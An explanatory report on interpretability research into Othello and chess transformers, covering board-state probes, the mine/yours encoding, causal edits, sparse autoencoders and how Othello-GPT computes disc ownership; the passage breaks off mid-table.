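# World models, rule heuristics and look-ahead in board-game transformers

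## The two games, the networks and the tools for looking inside them

A board-game transformer is a neural network of the same design as a language model, trained on Othello or chess instead of text. Researchers study these networks to find out what kind of computation produces good predictions. This work is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a network's output from its internal workings. Games suit it because their rules are short and exact. At any point in a game, a researcher can calculate what stands on each square and which moves are legal, and a strong chess engine will usually find the best move. Researchers can compare the network's internals with these results, whereas ordinary text provides no similar reference.

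Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether an Othello network that almost always names a legal move has stored "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves, or formed an internal representation of the board. Later researchers also asked whether the network, even if it represents the board, gets its answers from many local rules, each covering a few squares, or from one compact algorithm that works everywhere. For chess networks that pick strong moves, the question is whether they only match patterns on the present board or also work through future moves. The answer matters most for unfamiliar positions, where a correct algorithm would still work but local rules would work only if they covered the position.

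### Othello, and what a list of moves leaves out

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must outflank at least one enemy disc, so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of enemy discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The player then flips every outflanked disc. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, only lines that start from the newly placed disc count, so a disc that ends up between two enemy discs because of a flip stays as it is. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither side can move, after at most 60 moves, and whoever has more discs wins.

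Li and colleagues name squares with letters for rows and numbers for columns, so C4 lies directly below B4. In their setup Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. The official starting position is the mirror image, which makes no difference to play. Black moves first and can choose C5, D6, E3 or F4.

Suppose Black plays C5. Below it stand White's disc on D5 and then Black's disc on E5, so Black flips D5. White answers with C4. Below that stand Black's D4 and then White's E4, so White flips D4. It is now Black's turn again, and six squares hold discs:

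| Square | At the start | After Black plays C5 | After White plays C4 | Mine/yours, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | empty | empty | white | yours |
| C5 | empty | black | black | mine |
| D4 | black | black | white | yours |
| D5 | white | black | black | mine |
| E4 | white | white | white | yours |
| E5 | black | black | black | mine |

The last column uses the mine/yours encoding, which labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. The labels swap after every turn, even for discs that keep their colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced this encoding to the study of Othello networks, where it proved important.

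The full record of this game so far is "C5, C4". D4 does not appear in it, so its colour can only be found by working out the flips. That colour affects which moves are legal. Black's legal moves are B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3. If D4 were still black, D3 would be illegal, and B4 and F4 would be legal.

*MetaOthello* (2026) describes each game in this family by a starting board $B_0$, an update rule $U$ that turns a board and a move into the next board, and a validation rule $V$ that gives the legal moves on a board. After moves $m_1, \dots, m_k$, the board is $B_k = U(m_k, B_{k-1})$ and the legal moves are $V(B_k)$. A network that reads only the moves has to produce $V(B_k)$, but its training doesn't require it to compute $B_k$ first.

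### Rules, algorithms and world models

A compact algorithm is a procedure with a short description that gives the right answer in every position. Applying $U$ once per move and then $V$ is a compact algorithm, which a programmer can write in a few dozen lines. A rule heuristic is a local condition on a few squares or moves that shifts the prediction one way and may sometimes be wrong. An example is "A square next to an occupied square is probably a legal move." Every legal move satisfies this condition, but so do many illegal ones. In the position above, B5 touches two discs, but Black cannot play there. A large enough set of such rules, with some correcting the errors of others, can still be right nearly all the time, so a low error rate does not show whether a network runs a compact algorithm or a set of heuristics.

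Here, a world model is an internal representation of the board state (what is on each square) that the network uses to make its predictions. A network with a world model could use either kind of computation. For example, it might work out an accurate board state using many crude rules.

Other researchers use the term differently, and *World Models*, a 2026 survey, found no universally accepted definition. According to the survey, in reinforcement learning it usually means a learned model of how states follow one another, together with a predictor of rewards, which a system can use for planning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates models for understanding the present situation from models for predicting future ones. This report's narrower usage is close to that of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*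 They ask only for a representation of the current state, which a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute from the network's activations. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that no equally simple function can compute the state from the input or the output. To count the model as causal, they want evidence that it affects what the network does. They do not infer a world model from accuracy, because a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, and they think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

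### Transformers and the two kinds of network

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, the units of its input. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves to predict a legal next move, and each of its tokens is a square where a player has just placed a disc. There are 60 possible tokens because the four centre squares start out full. Othello-GPT turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers, and passes the sequence through eight layers. Each layer adds the result of its calculation to the vector at each position. This running vector is called the residual stream.

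Each layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads copy information between positions, with weights that depend on the content of both; Othello-GPT has eight heads per layer. The MLP then works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a simple nonlinear function and adds the result, scaled by output weights, back to the stream. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, per possible move, and the logits determine the probabilities.

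Language models and Othello-GPT also use causal masking, which limits attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. The prediction after move 14 therefore depends only on moves 1 to 14.

This design makes it hard to run the obvious compact algorithm, which is to update the board after every move, as a person following the game does. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, explained why a transformer cannot do this. If the board for move 20 is complete only at layer 5, then layer 5 at move 21 cannot use it, because each layer reads only what earlier layers have produced. Each update would therefore need at least one more layer, and the network has only eight layers for a game that can last 60 moves. The commenter allowed that there may be other ways to organise the computation, but was not sure that a more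 algorithmic solution is feasible in a network this size.

These studies use two kinds of network. The first reads a list of moves and has to reconstruct the board from them, if it uses a board at all. Othello-GPT is of this kind, as are chess models such as those in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which follow the design of the language model GPT-2. The second kind receives the board as input and has to choose a good move. The example is the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero ("Leela"), whose tokens are the 64 squares, with attention running in both directions between them. Since Leela is given the current board, it may be more informative to look inside it for traces of future boards.

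*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways Leela might choose a move. A heuristic could favour a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, purely because of how the pieces stand. Look-ahead means using representations of future moves to choose the present one. Search here means look-ahead that compares several possible lines of play, so a network that follows a single line to its end looks ahead without searching. A "move" is one turn by one player, which chess players call a ply or half-move. The complete Leela engine searches by using a separate program to call the network on many positions. Jenner and colleagues studied single passes through the network without that program, so any look-ahead they found had to take place between its layers.

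### Tools that read a network

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, to predict a property such as whether square D4 is empty, black or white. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe, usually a tiny neural network, can combine the activations in more complicated ways. If a probe predicts the property well in games it was not trained on, the activations contain the property in a form that this kind of classifier can recover.

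How much a probe's accuracy means depends on how easy the property is to guess. In the worked opening, a board that ignores flips is wrong on only two of the 64 squares, D4 and D5. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that over whole games, the moves without any flips predict about 80% of squares, against 46% for chance. A linear probe for black and white on Othello-GPT gets 74%, less than the moves alone, so it provides no evidence that the network computes the flips. The mine/yours probe gets 99%, which is evidence that it does.

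A strong enough probe could work out the board by itself from a network that had stored only the moves, because the moves determine the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about the first probes on Othello-GPT, which were nonlinear. Researchers can check for it by training the same probe on a network with random weights.

Even a perfect linear probe shows only a correlation between the activations and the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a simple case in which one part of the activations holds the world model and the later layers read only the other part. The probe succeeds even though the world model has no effect on the output. Wu (2026) similarly argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that a successful probe is evidence about what a network encodes but need not, by itself, establish that the network itself uses that information.

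The logit lens needs no training. The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the output layer early and see which moves the network would predict from that layer. Comparing layers shows how the prediction develops. The method can miss information that an early layer holds in a form meant for later layers, and like a probe, it does not establish cause and effect.

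Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, and adding a few of them together approximately reproduces any given activation. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) explains that researchers hope each direction will match one interpretable concept. They still have to work out what that concept is and whether the network uses it.

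### Tools that change a network

Researchers test for causes with an intervention, in which they change activations in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In the worked position, if Othello-GPT uses its representation of D4, editing that representation from white to black should make D3 less likely and B4 and F4 more likely, even though the input list of moves is unchanged. This result would be hard to explain if the network did not use its board representation, but it would not show how the network computed that representation.

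Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. A researcher might run Leela on a chess position and on the same position with one pawn removed, then copy one activation from the altered run into the original. If the best move loses much of its probability, that activation carried information the network needed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching in the opposite direction, from the original run into the altered one, tests whether the activation is enough to restore the original output. Both versions find only components that handle the difference between the two inputs and miss anything the network does identically with and without the pawn, so the results depend heavily on the choice of altered position.

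Ablation is a cruder method that removes everything a component carried by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. A large effect shows that something depends on the component, but a small effect is harder to interpret because other components sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which other components made up for about 70% of the loss.

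All three methods can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens with a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. If a patch combines the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$, the result is $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin and well outside the disc. This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate pathways that are inactive on normal inputs and happen to give the expected answer. The experiment then seems to confirm a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

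Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how serious this is by planting such silent pathways in four language models, then using a method that learns which directions to edit. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", with the kinds of pathway that are easiest to detect, 81–100% of the method's successes relied mostly on the planted pathways. But in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. The figure was about 30% for one kind of edit to a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a grammar task, and the paper's check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range. An intervention on a game network is therefore better evidence than a probe, especially when the edit is small and several methods agree.

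## The board inside Othello-GPT

### Training and legal moves

Li and colleagues generated 20 million random games to train Othello-GPT and about 3.8 million more to test it. Because each move was chosen at random from the legal ones, the best prediction after any list of moves gives every legal move the same probability and every other square none. The network started with random weights, and nothing in its 60 tokens indicates that C4 and C5 are neighbours.

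After training on random games, the network's most probable move was illegal in only 0.01% of test positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games between human players, which had an error rate of 5.17%. It had only about 112,000 training games, so the difference partly reflects the amount of data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on both kinds of game. With 20,000 games of either kind, every model made fewer illegal moves on championship games than on random ones. Models needed far more data to learn from random games. For those that started from random weights, 36–74% of moves were illegal after 2,000 random games, 8–16% after 2 million, and under 0.1% after the full set. Starting from weights already trained on text usually made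 the results worse.

To test whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5 from the training data. C5 is one of Black's four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The retrained network had an error rate of only 0.02%, although it had never seen the C5 games. Some of the test boards may have occurred in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but the network receives only moves, not boards. The result rules out recall of whole games, but not reliance on local regularities, such as which squares tend to become legal after which moves.

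The network also has weaknesses that the low error rate does not show. Garg ran the released network on 1,000 new random games and found that its top choice was legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% of positions after a pass, which the list of moves does not mark. Checking only the top choice is an easy test, because the network can pass it while giving some probability to illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* measured that probability and found that it grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Yuan and Søgaard's models made more errors when they had to produce two moves in a row. Even with the full set of random games, 3–6% of their answers were wrong.

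### Probes for black and white

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. Their linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. The lowest error on a network with random weights was 26.7%, so training the network made little difference to the linear probes' accuracy.

A linear probe can do this well without detecting the colour of any disc. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its token has appeared in the move list or it is one of the four centre squares, which is a linear function of the input. The probe can therefore get the empty squares right and guess the colours of the rest.

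The nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, did much better. Their error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer of Othello-GPT. On the random network it stayed above 25%, which suggests that the probes were not computing the board state by themselves. On the championship network, the lowest error was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT has a representation of the board and that it "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

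### Why the labels mattered

Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe on the same network with new labels, which marked each square as mine, yours or empty. The probe reached 99.6% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached at most 37% on a random network.

A disc that keeps its colour still switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so a linear probe for black and white fails.

Suppose the network stores a number $r$ for an occupied square, which is $+1$ for mine and $-1$ for yours. Suppose it also stores a number $t$, which is $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The colour of the disc then depends on whether the two numbers agree:

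| Player to move | $t$ | Stored label | $r$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | mine | +1 | black |
| Black | +1 | yours | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | mine | +1 | white |
| White | −1 | yours | −1 | black |

A linear probe for colour computes $ar + bt + k$, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black rows require $a + b + k > 0$ and $-a - b + k > 0$, which add up to $2k > 0$. The two white rows require $-a + b + k < 0$ and $a - b + k < 0$, which add up to $2k < 0$. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $k$ satisfies both.

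A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden neurons to tell black discs from white ones. If one computes $\max(0, r+t)$ and the other $\max(0, -r-t)$, their sum is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. So Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could have succeeded by combining two linear features.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) independently arrived at the mine/yours labels in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, using a network they trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares that their linear probe and Li and colleagues' black/white probes misclassify after each layer.

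| Layer | Black/white, linear | Black/white, nonlinear | Mine/yours, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

With the right labels, the simpler probe is more accurate at every layer. Its error falls gradually, which suggests that the network improves its representation of the board over several layers instead of producing it in one step. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game, when the network often computes the legal moves before the complete board.

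Nanda and colleagues draw the more general lesson that researchers can easily project their own categories onto a network. The rules treat the two players alike, so a network can use the same calculation to predict both players' moves if it labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. A person looking at the board would more naturally label the discs black and white. Nanda and colleagues also doubt that "linear" always has a clear meaning. If a neuron in a model of gravity held the square of a distance, one could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of the squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

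### How much the moves give away

Garg makes three estimates of how well the moves predict the squares without flips, each using more information than the one before. The move number and the square's position give 62% accuracy. Adding whether someone played on the square in the last four moves, which player it was, and how far the square is from the latest move raises this to 66%. Adding who placed each disc and when raises it to about 80%, or 81% for the mine/yours labels. Garg calls this best score without flips the floor.

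The moves fully determine the board, so a perfect reader would score 100%. Garg therefore measures a probe by the share of the remaining distance it covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The linear mine/yours probe scores 98.6% and covers 92% of the distance from the floor to perfect accuracy, while the linear black/white probe scores below the floor. Garg's nonlinear black/white probe scores 89% and covers 45% of that distance, but it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, and Garg treats these scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe has an error rate of 1.7% and would cover about 90% by the same formula, though it was tested on different games.

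The evidence still supports the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, most strongly for the mine/yours labels. How the network arrives at this board is still an open question. Garg points out that a baseline with rough rules for flips would score higher than 80%, and nobody has shown how well such rules could do.

### The structure of the representation

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The probe does not link the direction for "D4 is mine" to the directions for "D5 is mine" or "D4 is empty". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tests whether the network's representation of the board has more structure than this.

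Their probe learns one vector $\mathbf{r}_s$ for each square $s$ and one vector $\mathbf{f}_c$ for each content $c$ (mine, yours or empty). It also learns a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, which represents how squares and contents go together in the current position. The score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\ell_{s,c} = \mathbf{r}_s^{\top}\, \mathbf{B}\, \mathbf{f}_c .$$

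The probe must use the same three content vectors for every square. It still reaches 99% accuracy, with square vectors of length 52 and content vectors of length 2. When Lee and colleagues plotted the square vectors, the rows and columns of the board were visible, although the network had never received a board.

The probe has 56,582 parameters, about 14% fewer than a linear probe needs. The linear probe has 98,304, but a third of them are redundant. Adding the same vector to all three directions for a square leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters, would be enough. Lee and colleagues also report recovering the ordinary linear probes almost exactly from a version with square vectors of length 64, which is unsurprising because a probe of that size can express any linear probe. The shorter vectors are better evidence of shared structure, and they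 show a modest amount of it.

Unlike these probes, sparse autoencoders do not begin with a researcher's labels. Their first results on Othello-GPT were poor. One early attempt recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes earlier work that found single features for only 33 of the 192 square states. That work required each feature to have high precision and high recall, so a feature for "D4 is yours" had to be active only when D4 is yours, and every time D4 is yours. A feature for "D4 is yours and E4 is mine" would fail because it misses many positions where D4 is yours, even though it gives reliable information about two squares whenever it is active. The paper argues for testing instead whether all the features together are enough to reconstruct the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*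 (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the activations after the sixth layer of Othello and chess networks, where the results can be compared with the true board.

Later attempts did find features for the board. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) trained a dictionary on the output of every attention and MLP block. In the first layer, many features respond to the current move, sometimes together with the direction it flips discs. In the second to fifth layers, many features describe single squares, such as "F1 is the opponent's piece". In the sixth layer, features for empty squares and legal moves are common. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also reports a progression with depth, from fixed properties such as the board's edges to discs that change.

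*From States to Dynamics* instead used autoencoders to detect illegal moves in the input. Its detector measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. With raw activations, it scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of eight types of autoencoder raised this to about 75%, but the scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped a great deal.

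Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the results were. For models trained on random games, the similarity ranged from 73% to 97%, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. This is doubtful because the comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, whose top choices in random games were illegal 24–38% of the time. It also compared the models with each other rather than with the true board, so the similarity could arise because the models store the same moves in similar ways.

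### Editing the board

If Othello-GPT uses its board to choose moves, then changing the board inside the network should change the moves. Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and, in each, picked one disc to turn over in the network's activations while leaving the list of moves alone. They used the nonlinear probe to guide the edit. With $B'$ as the desired board and $\mathcal{L}$ as the probe's error in reading that board from the activation $x$, they repeatedly applied

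$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x, B')}{\partial x},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They edited only the activations at the latest move, starting in the middle of the network and repeating the edit after each later layer. The repetition was necessary because the network tended to undo the change. In one example they turned over the disc on C4, and the next layer restored its original colour. After further edits the new colour stayed.

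Each edit was scored by comparing the legal moves on the new board with the same number of the network's most probable moves. Illegal moves on the network's list and legal moves missing from it both counted as errors. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Because the lists have the same length, each illegal move on the network's list also leaves out a legal one and so produces two errors. At least 94% of the edits must therefore have given exactly the right list.

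Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have appeared in training, so the later layers must be able to work out legal moves from a board, at least to a large extent, rather than just recall which moves followed familiar positions.

The method has one weakness. Gradient descent can adjust all 512 numbers of an activation at several layers, and it might find some unusual combination that produces the right moves by a route the network does not normally take. Nanda and colleagues' version leaves much less room for this. They added a fixed direction from the linear probe to the residual stream at each layer:

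$$x' = x + \alpha p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the direction for mine, yours or empty on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They also tried erasing discs, which Li and colleagues had not done.

| Average number of errors | Turning a disc over | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Nonlinear edit | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The simple addition works at least as well as gradient descent. After move 30 it reduces the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board still affects the output in the part of the game where the network often finds legal moves early. Another direction, for discs that the latest move flipped, also affects the predictions.

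Edits with Lee and colleagues' structured probes also bring the errors close to zero, even when several squares change at once. But the researchers tried many edit strengths for each test position, so these results show how well the best strength works, not how well a fixed one would.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a given prediction. They changed the contents of each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the championship network, as expected if it had learned something about which moves are good.

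### Where in the network an edit works

Hazineh and colleagues tested each layer separately. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the network on one of them, and replaced its activation at a single layer with one that matched the board after the other move. If the network used the board at that layer, its output should have resembled the output for the other move. The replacement worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although the probe is most accurate there.

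Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found the same pattern in a new network of the same size. A single linear edit worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards. They infer that the early layers gather information from previous moves, that the representation of the board is complete after four or five layers, and that the remaining layers compute legal moves from it without using the earlier moves again. The sparse autoencoder results support this account, since features for legal moves appear in the sixth layer.

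This may also explain why Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers to change the predictions. They suggested that later layers might still use information from before the edit, or that the network undoes the edit. Brodjian and colleagues' result suggests that one edit is enough if it comes after the network has finished computing the board and before it has used it.

The last layers are a clear case of a probe succeeding on information the network no longer needs. Very small networks may be another. Hazineh and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and about 95% of its moves were legal. A linear probe read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the full network, where accuracy is 91%, well above Garg's 81% for placement without flips. But editing the board in the one-layer networks did not change the moves as expected.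 By contrast, a network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full one.

The one-layer result is weaker than it looks, because only the output layer comes after that single layer. Even a perfect representation of the board would be of little use there, since legality depends on whole lines of discs and the output layer can do little more than add up weighted numbers. The experiment does show that a network can make legal moves 95% of the time without first working out the full board and then using it to choose a move, so play at that level of accuracy is not evidence of a world model.

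### Changing the rules of the game

To test whether any network that learns to predict legal moves ends up with a board that researchers can edit, Brodjian and colleagues trained the same network on standard Othello and on three simpler games. In two of them, a player may place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own discs, including diagonally; one of these games has flips and the other doesn't. The third keeps the standard rule for placing discs but removes flips. A disc's colour in that game depends only on its square, so every match fills in the same checkerboard in a different order.

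They turned over one disc after 20 moves and measured the effect with an Edit Index, which is −1 if the prediction still matches the original board and +1 if it matches the edited one. They also gave each linear probe a skill score, where 0 means no better than always guessing a square's most common contents and 1 means perfect.

| Game | Probe skill, moves only | Probe skill, network | Edit Index, linear edit | Edit Index, gradient edit | Edit Index, inverse map |
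|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The linear and gradient edits use probes, as in the earlier studies. The inverse map is a small network trained to produce a whole activation from a board, and the edit replaces the original activation with the network's output.

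Probes read the board well in all four games, but all three edits work only in standard Othello. In the games without flips, a probe can read the board just as well from the list of moves, so its success there is no evidence of what the network has computed. The most surprising result is in adjacent placement without flips, where no edit works reliably even though legal moves still depend on the discs' colours. The inverse map works there only when Brodjian and colleagues fit it to a single point in the game, which raises the Edit Index to +0.86. The network's activations can therefore represent the edited board, but no single map from boards to activations works throughout the game.

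Brodjian and colleagues attribute the differences to what prediction requires. A network needs to keep only the information about the past that affects its predictions, so two histories with the same possible futures can share one internal state. On the fixed checkerboard, a disc's colour adds no information once the network has registered that the square is full, so it doesn't need to represent colour separately. In standard Othello, flips make the colours hard to work out and important for every later move, so there may be few shortcuts that predict as well as the board itself does.

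This explanation is still a hypothesis for Othello, but Brodjian and colleagues tested it in a simulated world of two moving discs, which the network receives as a row of pixels. Linear edits of the discs' positions had largely failed there, with an Edit Index of +0.21 in one version. The researchers then changed the training so that the network had to commit to an internal state before it received the viewpoint for the next frame, so the state had to work for every possible viewpoint. The Edit Index rose to +0.55. The gain disappeared when they let the network access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

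## How Othello-GPT works out whose disc is where

To represent the board after a list of moves, Othello-GPT has to compute which squares are occupied and who owns each disc. Occupancy is easy to compute because a filled square never becomes empty again, so the order of the moves doesn't matter. Ownership is harder because a disc can flip several times, and each flip depends on who owned the other discs in the line at that moment. Researchers have traced the occupancy computation in detail, but only parts of the ownership computation.

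### Empty squares

When an attention head in the first layer attends to a move $m$, it copies information about that move to a later position. If $E(m)$ is the token's vector, and $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the two matrices that head $h$ applies to it, the head adds a multiple of

$$\text{PLAYED}_h(m) = E(m)\,V_h\,O_h$$

to the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues compared this vector with their probe's direction for "this square is empty". They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average over the 60 playable squares was −0.862. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions would usually score within 0.1 of zero, so this is a very close match. The heads broadcast each move to later positions as a signal that its square is not empty.

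The probe's accuracy fits this account. Before the first attention layer, when the residual stream holds only the latest move and its number, the probe tells empty squares from occupied ones 76.8% of the time. Immediately after that layer it is right 98.9% of the time.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note, traces the computation through individual components. For each playable square, it identifies one first-layer neuron that is active only when a player has just placed a disc there. The neuron takes its input directly from the token, without attention, and its output marks the square as occupied. One attention head carries the move before the latest, and another carries the move before that. Other heads attend to longer stretches of the game and could carry the remaining moves, but this is the note's conjecture.

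This is close to a compact algorithm that marks a square as occupied if its token has appeared, but the network does some of the work more than once. The note points out that the token's vector could have marked the square without the extra neuron. *othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post about a smaller network trained on a 6×6 board, describes a similar repetition. Over half of the output of one attention head in the third layer concerns whether square D5 is empty, although the network already computes the empty squares in the first layer.

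### Heads that follow one player

The mine/yours labels swap after every move, so a label copied from one move ago has to be swapped, but one copied from two moves ago does not. A head that attended equally to all earlier moves would mix labels that need swapping with labels that don't.

Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to one player's moves, and so only to every second position. Hazineh and colleagues classified all the heads in the network they trained. In the table, "own" means the moves of the player about to move, and "opponent's" means those of the player who has just moved.

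| Layer | Own moves (%) | Opponent's moves (%) | First or latest moves only (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 38 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 38 | 0 | 13 |
| 7 | 10 | 12 | 29 | 49 |
| 8 | 0 | 26 | 49 | 24 |

In the third and fourth layers, almost every head attends to only one player's moves. This pattern breaks down in the last two layers, after the network has computed most of the board state. Hazineh and colleagues also noticed that heads in early layers attend to moves from the whole game, while heads in later layers attend mainly to recent moves.

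*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example of this copying in a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters. After White's move 8, one head retrieves a white disc from the position of White's move 6 and keeps its label. Another head retrieves three black discs from the position of Black's move 7 and swaps their labels.

### Discs that have just flipped

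Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to find the discs that the latest move flipped. In Brodjian and colleagues' games, a move flips 2.2 discs on average, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would be right on about 97% of squares. Nanda and colleagues therefore report the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flips and raises few false alarms. The score rises from 75% after the first layer to 92% after the third and 97% after the sixth.

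They then tested whether this information affects the predictions. They picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction from the activations, which should make the network predict moves as if the disc had kept its colour. Measured against the legal moves on that altered board, the average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a 71% reduction. In their main experiment, adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to turn a disc over removed 96% of the errors. The flip information therefore affects the predictions, but less fully than the ownership labels do.

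In one example, the six-layer network detected a flip after White, Black and White placed discs next to each other on a line in three consecutive moves. Attention in the first layer retrieved the three discs with their colours, and the MLP in the second layer combined them, like an AND gate, to compute that the middle disc had flipped. The network can do this early because the calculation uses only who placed each disc. The result would be wrong if Black's move had already flipped White's first disc.

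### A rule for one column

In their interim report on reverse-engineering Othello-GPT, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager (2024) proposed that the network computes who owns each disc by adding up many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. Their main example is L1N421, neuron 421 in the second layer (layers are counted from 0). *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* is a note explaining what this one neuron does.

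The investigation began with a position in which a player had just played A4. After the first layer, the probe gave C4 about the same probability of being "mine" as "yours". After the second it correctly read "yours", and L1N421 had made the largest contribution to the change. Across 50 games, the neuron followed this rule:

*If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

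The three squares run straight down from A4, and D4 is always occupied because it is a centre square. "Yours" refers to the player who has just played A4, because the other player is about to move. The rule describes what happens when the new disc captures down the column, but the neuron does not detect whether that capture happened. The table shows four possible cases in which Black plays A4, so "yours" means black. In the last three, the move is legal because it captures along the top row or a diagonal.

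| B4, C4, D4 before the move | After the move | Correct labels | Effect of L1N421 |
|---|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | black, black, black | yours, yours, yours | right on all three |
| empty, white, black | empty, white, black | empty, mine, yours | none, because B4 is empty |
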